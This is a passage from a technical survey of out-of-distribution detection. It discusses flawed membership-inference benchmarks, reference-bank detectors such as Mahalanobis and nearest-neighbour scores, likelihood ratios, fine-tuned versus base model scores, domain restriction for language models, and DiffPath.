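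A clean test of such an attack splits one dataset at random, trains the model on one part, and measures how well the attack tells the two parts apart. Both parts come from the same distribution, so even a perfect absolute detector would do no better than chance, and the attack can succeed only by using traces of individual training examples. But large models seldom come with a random held-out split, so researchers have assembled non-members afterwards from other sources or later dates. An attack can then succeed by recognising the source or the date.

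Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how much this matters in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They built simple "blind" classifiers that look at the data but never query the model, and compared them with the best published attacks on eight datasets. In the table, "found at 1%" is the share of members a method identifies when it wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members.

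| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months vs one | found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month vs one | found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
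| Project Gutenberg | found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The clues were often trivial. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023, so searching the text for dates already beats the best attack. In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions are machine translations into English, which lack the odd characters found in some original captions. The Gutenberg books all date from 1850 to 1910, but Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its site later, when the links in its prefaces ended in .html instead of .htm. Even the dataset that compares papers from February and March 2023 has a detectable shift. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a label connected with a conference deadline that month.

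Three of the eight margins are less than one percentage point, and Das and colleagues rebuilt some of the datasets because the originals were not public. Most of the blind classifiers also learned from labelled members and non-members, an advantage that many attacks lack. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the attacks extract nothing from the models, but it does remove the evidence that they extract something, because the data alone could account for their reported success.

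Later work found the same problem in tests of vision-language models, which take both images and text. In *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on 300 pictures from a benchmark whose members are older Flickr photographs and whose non-members are recent ones. The classifier had no access to any vision-language model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.991, higher than every attack they tried. It reached 0.874 on a second benchmark, which uses real images as members and images generated by DALL-E as non-members. A few attacks on one model did better on that benchmark, with a highest score of 0.949.

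Zhu and colleagues then recombined the benchmarks into two sets, one containing only members, half from each benchmark, and the other containing only non-members. An attack that measured membership would score about 0.5 on both. The highest scores were 0.909 and 0.905, and one attack scored 0.017, so it separated the pictures almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one it assumes. When they used random splits of real training data instead, the attacks did only slightly better than chance.

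Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *OpenLVLM-MIA*. They trained a vision-language model entirely on public data, so they knew whether each image was in the training set, and matched members and non-members by period and type of source. A classifier using only image features scored 0.949 on the older Flickr benchmark but between 0.515 and 0.583 on the new one. The published attacks also fell to about 0.5 there.

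Membership inference can work in some cases. Zhu and colleagues found it feasible when a model was fine-tuned for several passes over its data, when the auditor had the original captions, or when the auditor could pool evidence over a set of images. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) also found distribution shifts in existing datasets, but reports success on fine-tuned models with an attack based on how a model responds to altered versions of an input. A single pass through an enormous corpus seems to leave much fainter traces of each example.

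Tests of absolute detection have the same weakness as these benchmarks. A classifier that never used a CIFAR-10 model could easily learn to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. To show that a score reflects the training distribution, a tester has to change what the model trained on and check that the score changes accordingly.

### Undisclosed and multi-stage training data

That check requires control over the training data, or at least knowledge of it, and outsiders have neither for most commercial models. Wang and colleagues classify each stage of training by how much of its data an outsider can see. A stage's distribution is fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset is available, and unobservable if there is no sample. Pretraining data for proprietary models is often partially observable at best.

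Wang and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution for the model as a whole if it is unlikely under the data of any training stage that matters for the task. The remedy depends on which stage that is. With the oddly formatted coding request mentioned earlier, the model probably has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction. The definition leaves open what "unlikely" means, so a user who defines it by a density threshold faces the coordinate problem at every stage.

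When the training data are hidden, researchers may look for indirect evidence in the model's behaviour. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 40,000 yes-or-no items, each asking whether a picture contains a certain kind of object. It uses CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that match images with text, to select the out-of-distribution items. A model flags an item as out-of-distribution if it gives the picture and the correct category a low match score or ranks another category higher. Items flagged by both models count as hard and those flagged by only one as simple, and people then check samples of the result. Most of the vision-language models tested were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard items than on the in-distribution ones. GPT-4o, the best of the closed models, performed 26% worse.

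Lin and colleagues searched the open models' training data for matching image-text pairs and reported negligible overlap in 49 of 50 cases. They can't search the training data of closed models, so they assume the items are also out-of-distribution for a closed model if its accuracy drops by about as much as the open models' accuracy does.

This inference risks being circular. CLIP and BLIP-2 are used to select items that they match poorly, and other models then do poorly on those items too. A tiny traffic light half hidden behind a tree would produce this pattern even if the training data contained thousands like it. Many of the pictures come from the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that, as Zhu and colleagues point out, developers widely use to train open vision-language models. By the absolute definition, these photographs are probably in-distribution for such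 models. Lin and colleagues call the items out-of-distribution because the questions are about minor or oddly shaped objects. Their results show that the models have trouble with such objects, but not whether the objects were rare in a closed model's training data. The evidence would be better if the in-distribution items were just as small and hidden but known to be common in training.

### A language model with a known corpus

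The absolute question is easier to study when the training corpus is public. Hofmann and colleagues compared several detectors on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, which is a large open text collection with an official test set. They treated text from the Pile as in-distribution and text from five other collections as out-of-distribution. Perplexity can be computed from the model alone. The other detectors compare the model's features for a new text with its features for Pile text, so using them to address the absolute question requires a bank of training data.

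AP-OOD, the detector that Hofmann and colleagues propose, tries to avoid losing information when it summarises a text. A language model produces one feature vector per token. The usual Mahalanobis method averages these vectors and measures how far the average is from the mean for the training texts, allowing for how much each direction normally varies. Averaging can hide anomalies. If normal texts have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while odd texts have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the average is (0, 0) for both. AP-OOD learns several directions w₁, …, w_M from the training texts. In its basic form it computes

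d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · z̄ⱼ − wⱼ · μⱼ)²,

where z̄ⱼ is a weighted average of the text's token vectors, with most weight on the tokens that point along wⱼ, and μⱼ is the same kind of average over the training texts. In the example, a direction near (1, 1) picks out a token that normal texts have and odd texts lack.

| AUROC, with the Pile as in-distribution | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | AP-OOD |
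|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.880 |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.991 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.867 |

A bank of training data was not enough for a detector to beat perplexity. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors did worse than perplexity on average, and both ranked 4chan posts as more normal than the Pile. AP-OOD had the best mean, but almost all of its lead over perplexity came from the 4chan posts and the annual reports. On the other three collections, the two scores were within about 0.02. Outliers may also have indirectly improved AP-OOD's results, because Hofmann and colleagues generally choose its settings by testing it on an auxiliary outlier set.

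The means are also less impressive at a practical threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of Pile text, AP-OOD still accepts 56% of the out-of-distribution texts on average, compared with 59% for perplexity. For annual reports it accepts 91%, more than perplexity does. Incorrect labels may explain some of these results. The reports are public documents from 1993 to 2020, and the Pile is broad enough that it may contain very similar text. If it does, a good absolute detector should accept many of the reports.

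## How does a reference bank decide what counts as in-distribution?

A detector with a reference bank accepts an input as in-distribution when its encoder features are similar enough to those of the stored examples. The choice of examples determines what the input is compared with, but the result also depends on the encoder, how the detector summarises the bank, and the threshold. Some detectors also use a second reference, called a background, and judge an input by how much better it fits the bank than the background.

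### From a bank to a decision

Most bank-based detectors follow the same steps:

1. Pass every example in the bank through the encoder.
2. Store the resulting features, or reduce them to a summary such as an average.
3. Pass the new input, called the query, through the same encoder.
4. Compute a score for how far the query departs from the stored features or the summary.
5. Flag the query if its score exceeds a threshold chosen on examples from the same source as the bank.

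*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) derives the threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate α. The detector scores each of the n reference examples, sorts the scores and takes the one at position n(1 − α). With 1,000 examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, and the detector should flag about 5% of new inputs from the same source. An example can't count as its own neighbour, because its nearest distance would then be zero. Using held-out examples avoids this problem, and it also avoids the bias that arises because an average fits the examples used to compute it slightly better than new ones. The threshold is set without any outliers, so it controls the false-alarm rate but not the share of outliers detected.

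### Three measures of departure

The nearest-neighbour score keeps the whole bank. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first divide each feature vector by its length, so that every vector z has length 1. The score is the distance from the query to its k-th closest bank example z₍ₖ₎:

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

On CIFAR-10 they use 50,000 training images as the bank, 512 features and k = 50.

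This distance is also an estimate of local density. A ball of radius rₖ around the query contains k of the n examples, and dividing the share k/n by the ball's volume gives

p̂(z) = k / (c · n · rₖᵐ⁻¹),

where m is the number of features and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. A larger rₖ always means a lower estimated density, so both rank queries identically. The density values themselves are fragile, though. With 512 features, a 1% increase in rₖ divides the estimate by about 160. The proof that the estimate approaches the true density is also of little help at this size. Its error bound contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which should be near zero but is 0.99 for the CIFAR-10 settings. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments.

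Dividing each feature vector by its length reduced FPR95 by 61 percentage points on ImageNet. In-distribution pictures tend to have longer feature vectors than outliers, so without the division they are far from one another.

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the bank with its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

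A deviation counts for less in directions where the bank varies a lot. Apart from a constant, d² is −2 times the log-density of a Gaussian fitted to the bank, so the score estimates density under the assumption that the features form a single ellipsoidal cloud. The score of Rouzoumka and colleagues is a simpler version that ignores correlations between features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the single-cloud assumption by giving each class its own mean, with one shared covariance, and using the distance to the nearest class mean.

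Kernel density estimation places a small bump, usually a Gaussian of width h, on every bank example and averages them:

p̂(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ K_h(z − zᵢ).

The score is −log p̂(z). It requires no assumption about the bank's overall shape, but someone has to choose h. Suppose there is one feature, with half of the bank at −5 and half at 5.

| Score (higher is more out-of-distribution) | Query at 0 | Query at 5 |
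|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 5 | 0 |
| Kernel density, h = 1 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Kernel density, h = 10 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

No bank example is near 0, yet 0 scores as the most normal point under the Mahalanobis distance because it is the bank's mean. It also scores as most normal under kernel density estimation if the kernel is very wide. *Rainproof* reports this problem in text generators, whose features form several clusters. A classifier's developer can fit one Gaussian per class, but text generation has no classes to divide the bank by.

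A detector can work well on some outliers even when its model fits the features poorly. The Mahalanobis detector assumes that each class is Gaussian, but Sun and colleagues tested their features statistically and found that the classes were not. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier, Mahalanobis had an average FPR95 of 38%, against 29% for the nearest-neighbour detector, but the ranking depended on the outliers. Mahalanobis accepted 9% of SVHN pictures and nearest neighbours accepted 28%. On photographs of places, Mahalanobis accepted 84% and nearest neighbours accepted 48%.

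The measures also differ in what a user must store and update. With 50,000 images and 512 features, a nearest-neighbour bank holds 25.6 million numbers, while ten class means and a shared covariance matrix take about 267,000. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, propose a compromise that divides each class into clusters and stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. With 512 features, each cluster would need 1,024 numbers. An image can then be scored by counting how many of its features fall outside the ranges of each cluster in its predicted class, and taking the smallest count. Updates are easy because adding an example to a cluster can only widen its ranges, but a single mislabelled example can widen them too.

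### What the encoder leaves out

Suppose an encoder produces two features that are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in each of two banks. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary squared distance from a bank's centre. A query at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from a bank centred at (0, 0) and 1 from a bank centred at (4, 0). If the features are Gaussian, a threshold of 5.99 accepts 95% of inputs from the bank's distribution. At this threshold, the detector flags the query with the first bank and accepts the same query with the second.

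Now suppose that the encoder drops the first feature. The query and both bank centres are at 0 in the remaining feature, so both distances are 0 and the detector accepts the query whichever bank it uses. Changing the threshold or enlarging the bank would not help, because the encoder has removed the only information that could make the two banks give different results.

Shrinking a feature does less harm than dropping it, at least for some scores. If the encoder divides the first feature by ten, the query moves to (0.3, 0) and the first bank's variance in that direction falls to 0.01. The squared Mahalanobis distance is still 0.09/0.01 = 9. A nearest-neighbour detector does not adjust for variance, so the first feature would contribute much less to its distances. Reversible linear changes of features do not affect the Mahalanobis distance, which removes part of the coordinate problem that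 Le Lan and Dinh describe. Nonlinear changes can still alter the ranking.

A network also produces different features at each layer. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and computed the Mahalanobis score at several depths. For two of the outlier datasets, features from earlier layers often worked better than the final ones. The final layers only have to separate the ten classes, so they may have discarded differences that matter for detection.

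### Comparing the bank with a background

A bank provides only one of the two densities in the ideal detector's ratio. The other is the density of the outliers, and a background reference is a guess at it. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes several published methods this way, including one that uses a model of images in general as the background. Plain likelihood also fits this description, with a background in which every possible input is equally probable.

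Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make a background by damaging the in-distribution data. They train one generative model on the original data and a second, with the same architecture, on copies in which they have randomly replaced some of the pixels or letters, typically 10% to 20%. The damage destroys meaningful patterns but leaves general statistics such as the amount of empty space. With the sign set so that higher means more out-of-distribution, the score is

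log p_background(x) − log p_main(x).

Suppose that each picture consists of empty space and an object, and measure improbability in bits:

| | Empty space, either model | Object, main model | Object, background model | Main total | Main minus background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (in-distribution) | 900 | 500 | 800 | 1,400 | −300 |
| Digit (outlier) | 400 | 300 | 300 | 700 | 0 |

The digit looks more normal than the clothing when they are scored by total bits. Subtracting the background model's bits from the main model's cancels the empty space, and the digit then gets the higher score because only the clothing contains patterns that the main model learned and the background model did not.

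For Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the ratio raised the average AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. Ren, Liu and colleagues also tested it on bacterial DNA, with ten classes discovered before 2011 as in-distribution and 60 discovered after 2016 as outliers. Likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's proportion of the bases G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether the class is new. The ratio mostly removed this dependence, and the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. They chose the amount of damage to the background model's training data using other outliers, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the background was not entirely independent of outlier data.

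The choice of background can determine whether the likelihood-ratio method works. Ren, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.93 for the method on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.064 on the same pair, in a table that carries over results from earlier work. Differences in the generative model and in how the background was trained probably account for much of this gap. If the background doesn't cancel the effect of SVHN's simpler images, the original problem remains.

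### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, apply the same idea to features. They fit a Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance, and a background Gaussian to the whole training set without its labels. If MDₖ is the squared distance to class k and MD₀ the squared distance to the background, the score is the smallest value over the classes of

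RMDₖ = MDₖ − MD₀.

Apart from constants, this is a log-likelihood ratio between the background and the nearest class. It measures whether an input looks like a particular class or just like the collection as a whole.

Suppose two equally common classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each class has variance 1 in both features. The classes differ only in the first feature, which has variance 10 over the whole collection, while the second still has variance 1.

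| Input | Nearest MDₖ | MD₀ | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), a noisy member of the second class | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), an outlier between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 10), an outlier in the second feature | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |

The ordinary distance can't separate the first two inputs, but the relative distance can, because the second feature cancels. The same cancellation makes the relative distance miss the third input, which the ordinary distance would easily flag. If the background were broader, with a variance of 100 instead of 1 in the second feature, the relative distances would be about 8, 9 and 98. The detector would then easily catch the third input but would hardly separate the first two.

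Ren, Fort and colleagues recommend the relative distance for near-OOD data, where the useful differences often lie in a few directions. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, about 120 directions separated the two datasets, and the rest mostly added noise. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810. It was also more stable during training. On the bacterial DNA task, the ordinary distance reached an AUROC of 0.662 early on and then fell to 0.531, even as the classifier's test accuracy improved, while the relative distance ended at 0.690. But when they fine-tuned a large pretrained image model on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance did slightly better (0.944 vs 0.931). They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that the background is meant to cancel.

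The method needs class labels, because with a single unlabelled class MDₖ and MD₀ are the same and every input scores zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) adapts it to models that generate one text from another, such as summarisers, which have no class labels. The adapted method fits one Gaussian to the training domain and another to background data, then scores a text by how much closer it is to the first than to the second. With a summariser trained on news, the same legal document could therefore get different scores depending on whether the background data contained legal text.

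### A fine-tuned language model and its base

Language models often come with a ready-made background. A developer who fine-tunes a general model on legal documents has both the fine-tuned model and the original, called the base model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the ratio

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

The score is low when fine-tuning has made a text more probable. Suppose a long contract takes 400 bits to encode under the base model and 300 under the fine-tuned one, while a short recipe takes 200 and 230. Ranking by the fine-tuned model's probability alone would put the recipe first because it is shorter. The log₂ ratio of base to fine-tuned probability is −100 for the contract and +30 for the recipe, so it correctly ranks the contract as more in-distribution.

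Length had this effect in one of their experiments. The in-distribution texts were posts from online newsgroups, and the outliers were much shorter sentences from film reviews. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, while the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

The fine-tuning data serve as the reference bank here, but the detector stores them only through their effect on the model's weights, so changing the bank requires fine-tuning again. The ratio therefore addresses the absolute question for fine-tuning, not for pretraining.

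The base model is a good background if outliers are ordinary language from other domains, but spam often isn't. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages only, then tried a second background made by fine-tuning the base model on spam.

| AUROC, Llama 2 7B | Plain likelihood | Ratio, general background | Ratio, spam background |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
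| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

They attribute the weak SMS result to deliberate misspellings, to which both models assign low probability. Dividing one small probability by another cancels the signal that plain likelihood uses. Using spam as the background restores that signal, but the score then measures whether a message resembles legitimate messages more than known spam. This is close to ordinary spam classification, and a new kind of unwanted message might resemble neither legitimate messages nor known spam.

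### The reference inside a classifier

Maximum softmax probability, the classifier's highest class probability, uses the trained output layer as an implicit reference instead of a bank. For features z, that layer gives class c a probability proportional to exp(w_c · z + b_c), where the weights w_c and bias b_c are learned from labelled training data.

Lee and colleagues show how this relates to the Mahalanobis distance. If each class is Gaussian with mean μ_c and a shared covariance Σ, the probability of class c given z has exactly the softmax form, with

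w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log(share of class c).

The output weights contain information about the class means. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which grows as an input moves away from all the data, is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. Suppose that two equally common classes have means −1 and 1 and variance 1. At z = 1, the mean of the second class, the highest softmax probability is 0.88 and the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean is 0. At z = 10, far from both classes, the highest probability is more than 0.99999999 and the squared distance is 81. Softmax probability measures how clearly an input belongs to one class rather than another, so it can be high for an input that resembles neither.

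Gaussian classes lead to the softmax form, but a trained softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features, and the test by Sun and colleagues suggests that real ones often don't. Even so, the Mahalanobis distance can be more useful than softmax probability. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Lee and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.939 with the basic Mahalanobis score and 0.899 with softmax probability from the same network.

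An explicit reference is much easier to replace. To add a class to a Mahalanobis detector, Lee and colleagues compute the mean of the new examples and update the covariance, without retraining the network. A softmax score requires a new output layer, trained on labelled examples of the new in-distribution classes, and perhaps a new encoder.

### Frozen encoders with replaceable references

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by freezing the encoder and fitting only small components to each in-distribution set. Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*, do this with general-purpose image encoders such as CLIP. They train a new output layer on the frozen features and also compute the mean of each class. Each image then gets two scores per class, one from the output layer and one for its similarity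 to the class mean. The two scores were complementary. With CLIP features, the output layer had the higher average AUROC when only the categories changed (0.944 against 0.851), and the class means were slightly better when the image style changed too (0.981 against 0.970).

For each class, the detector combines the two measures by fitting a Gaussian to the in-distribution examples and comparing it with a very broad background Gaussian. The background is centred on zero because outliers are assumed to match a class weakly on both measures. This shifts the accepted region toward strong matches, whereas a uniform background would make the detector flag unusually strong matches as readily as unusually weak ones. The user then chooses an acceptable rejection rate, which applies to each class separately because a single threshold on raw output scores can reject many members of one class and few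 of another.

Barkley and colleagues dispense with labels altogether. They compare two detectors on the frozen features of DINOv3, a family of image encoders, and Qwen3, a family of language models. One is the Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the bank's features and uses it to estimate the slope s(z) of the log-density and its curvature κ(z). It reduces them to

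T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z).

For a standard Gaussian with d features, T is ‖z‖²/d. It is about 1 for typical samples, 0 at the centre and 4 at twice the typical distance from the centre. ReSCOPED fits a kernel density to the values of T in the bank and flags queries whose values are rare, whether high or low. This one-dimensional density avoids having to estimate density over hundreds of features, but it gives the same score to any two inputs with the same T.

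The more elaborate detector had little advantage with a large encoder. On two difficult near-OOD datasets, with 200 ImageNet categories as in-distribution, Mahalanobis had an average AUROC of 0.707 and ReSCOPED 0.614 when using the smallest DINOv3 model. With the largest, the averages were 0.887 and 0.882. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve, though they compared only these two. The Mahalanobis detector also worked whichever dataset supplied the reference bank. With the largest encoder, its AUROC rounded to 1.000 on both CIFAR-10 vs CelebA and CelebA vs CIFAR-10. If the score did not depend on the bank, those two AUROCs would have to sum to 1.

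### Restricting a language model to a domain

A company that deploys a general language model as a banking assistant may want it to decline questions about cooking. The model probably saw plenty of recipes in training, so an absolute detector is unlikely to flag these questions. The company needs a relative detector whose reference bank contains banking requests.

Barkley and colleagues show how such a gate could work with Qwen3. The model has to process a request before answering it, and the detector reuses the features from that step. It averages them over the tokens and computes a score. If the score is above the 99th percentile for in-distribution requests, the system can refuse the request or send it to another model. At this threshold, about 1% of legitimate requests will still fail the check. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds. The detector can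 also update its score as it processes more tokens, but scores based on only the first few are unstable.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) builds a detector from a frozen Gemma 2 model and only in-scope examples. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the model's internal state into about 16,000 features. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. The detector averages the features over the text, discards those that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest. It then counts how often feature i at one layer occurs with feature j at the next in the in-scope examples, and uses the counts to estimate the probabilities p(j | i). A new text's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its pairs, so rarer pairs raise the score more. A pair with probability 0.1 contributes 2.3, and one with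 probability 0.0001 contributes 9.2.

The bank in this method is a table of transitions. A preliminary version only checked whether patterns had occurred in the in-scope data. Its mean AUROC was 0.845 with single features and 0.916 with pairs of features from adjacent layers. Sequences of three did no better than pairs. The full method, which doesn't fine-tune the language model, was competitive with the fine-tuned/base ratio on three near-OOD datasets.

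The detector did much worse on CLINC150, a set of short requests to a virtual assistant with 150 narrow categories, when it used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the resolution of the features, since many distinct requests activate the same broad concepts. If they are right, this is a practical case of an encoder dropping a coordinate needed for detection. Keeping only ten features per layer may also have hurt performance. Barkley and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.867 on CLINC150 from a Qwen3 model of similar size, using just the Mahalanobis distance on averaged features. The models differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a frozen model of this size can retain much of the necessary information.

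Short questions are also difficult for the fine-tuned/base ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first and include the answer in the score. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a model fine-tuned for mathematics produced a pointless calculation with percentages of states. In separating mathematics problems from general yes-or-no questions, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130, and the ratio for the answer given the question had 0.751. With a legal model and the same yes-or-no questions, the ratio for the answer given the question fell to 0.131, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.888. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 0.5 in all their tests. A developer who has no out-of-scope examples would have trouble knowing which version to use.

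## What happens when the model and the reference bank come from different sources?

A detector can work well with a bank of images unlike anything in its model's training data. In this cross-source setting, the model is trained on one dataset and the bank of in-distribution images comes from another. Using the same source for both, the matched setting, often helps, but in one well-documented case a model trained on the outliers did far better than one trained on the in-distribution data. A bank is useful only if the model's features differ between the bank and the outliers, and training on the in-distribution data does not guarantee that.

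### One encoder for every bank

Around 2021, the leading methods for unlabelled data first trained an encoder on the in-distribution images, then applied a simple detector to its features. Each new in-distribution set therefore required another round of training. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data for Outlier Detection?*, tested whether this retraining was necessary. For every task, they used the same encoder, trained on ImageNet, and scored inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from the bank's features. This encoder was competitive with encoders trained separately on each in-distribution set.

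In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) asked the same question about text. Developers usually fine-tuned a language model on in-distribution text before using it as a detector. Uppaal and colleagues skipped this step and found that pretrained models were nearly perfect at recognising text from another domain. A change of domain is fairly easy to detect, though, because vocabulary and style tend to change along with the subject.

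Generative models seemed harder to share between tasks because their usual scores estimate the density of the training data. DiffPath (Heng et al., 2024) avoids this problem by using a diffusion model as an encoder and a reference bank to define what is normal.

### How DiffPath works

During training, a diffusion model receives images mixed with different amounts of random noise and learns to predict the noise. The trained model also defines a path that gradually turns any image into pure noise. DiffPath measures the shape of this path:

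1. Follow the path for ten steps from each image in the in-distribution training set, and record the noise prediction ε at each step. It has one value per pixel and colour channel.
2. Compute how much ε changes between steps. The prediction itself describes how fast the path moves, and its change approximates the path's curvature.
3. Raise the values of ε to the first, second and third powers, and add up each over all pixels and steps. Do the same for the changes in ε. This gives six numbers per image.
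4. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a density made up of many Gaussian clouds, to the six numbers from the in-distribution images.
5. Compute the same six numbers for a new image, and flag it if the fitted density there is low.

A user who changes the in-distribution set repeats these steps with the same network, so only the fitted density changes.

A one-dimensional example shows how a model trained on one source can separate two others. If the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the ideal noise prediction along the path is proportional to the starting value x, so the sum of its squares is proportional to x². Suppose the bank's values are close to 3 and the outliers' are close to 6. Their squares are near 9 and 36, so a density fitted to the bank will flag the outliers, even though the model was trained on neither group. Outliers near −3 would have the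 same squares as the bank, so a detector using only squares would miss them, but the first powers, 3 and −3, would still separate the two groups.

Heng and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with real images by reversing the sign of every pixel in CIFAR-10, which turns each picture into a photographic negative. A simpler version of DiffPath, which uses only the squared changes in ε, had an AUROC of 0.500 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from its negatives. The version that uses all six numbers had an AUROC of 0.994.

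The theory behind DiffPath only partly covers this use of a single model. Heng and colleagues prove that the divergence between two distributions is related to the squared difference between their noise predictions along the path, but the theorem assumes a separate, accurate model for each distribution. The case for sharing one model rests on the observation that generators trained on ImageNet or on faces also turn pictures from other datasets into something close to pure noise, though traces of the original picture sometimes remain. Taking more steps along the path should bring the calculation closer to the theory, but it did not improve detection. With a generator trained on CelebA, the average AUROC over the 12 pairs was 0.931 with ten steps and 0.910 with 50.

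### Changing the generator's training data

Heng and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping the method the same. Like Rouzoumka and colleagues, they used CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the in-distribution set. They used CIFAR-100 and Textures, a collection of photographs of surfaces, only as outliers. The table groups the 12 pairs by whether they include CelebA.

| AUROC, by the generator's training data | All 12 pairs | Six pairs without CelebA | Six pairs with CelebA | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 |
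|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.931 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.897 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.853 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.484 | 0.719 |
| ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.502 | 0.807 |
| SVHN | 0.838 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.482 | 0.706 |
| None (random weights) | 0.501 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.426 | 0.577 |

CIFAR-10 vs CelebA is the most surprising pair. The matched generator, trained on CIFAR-10, scored 0.484, slightly worse than chance, while the generator trained on CelebA, the outlier dataset, scored 0.897. An ideal absolute detector built on the CelebA generator would have scored 0. The bank of CIFAR-10 images evidently determined what counted as normal, even though the generator was trained on CelebA faces.

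One possible explanation is that CIFAR-10 is much more varied than CelebA. If a generator's statistics for faces fall in a narrow range inside the broad range for objects, faces will look normal against a bank of objects, but many objects will look unusual against a bank of faces. This would fit the asymmetry in the last two columns, where the CIFAR-10 generator scored 0.484 in one direction and 0.719 in the other. Training the generator on faces may then produce statistics that separate faces from objects. Heng and colleagues conclude that DiffPath benefits when the generator has trained on the inliers, but in CIFAR-10 vs CelebA the faces are the outliers.

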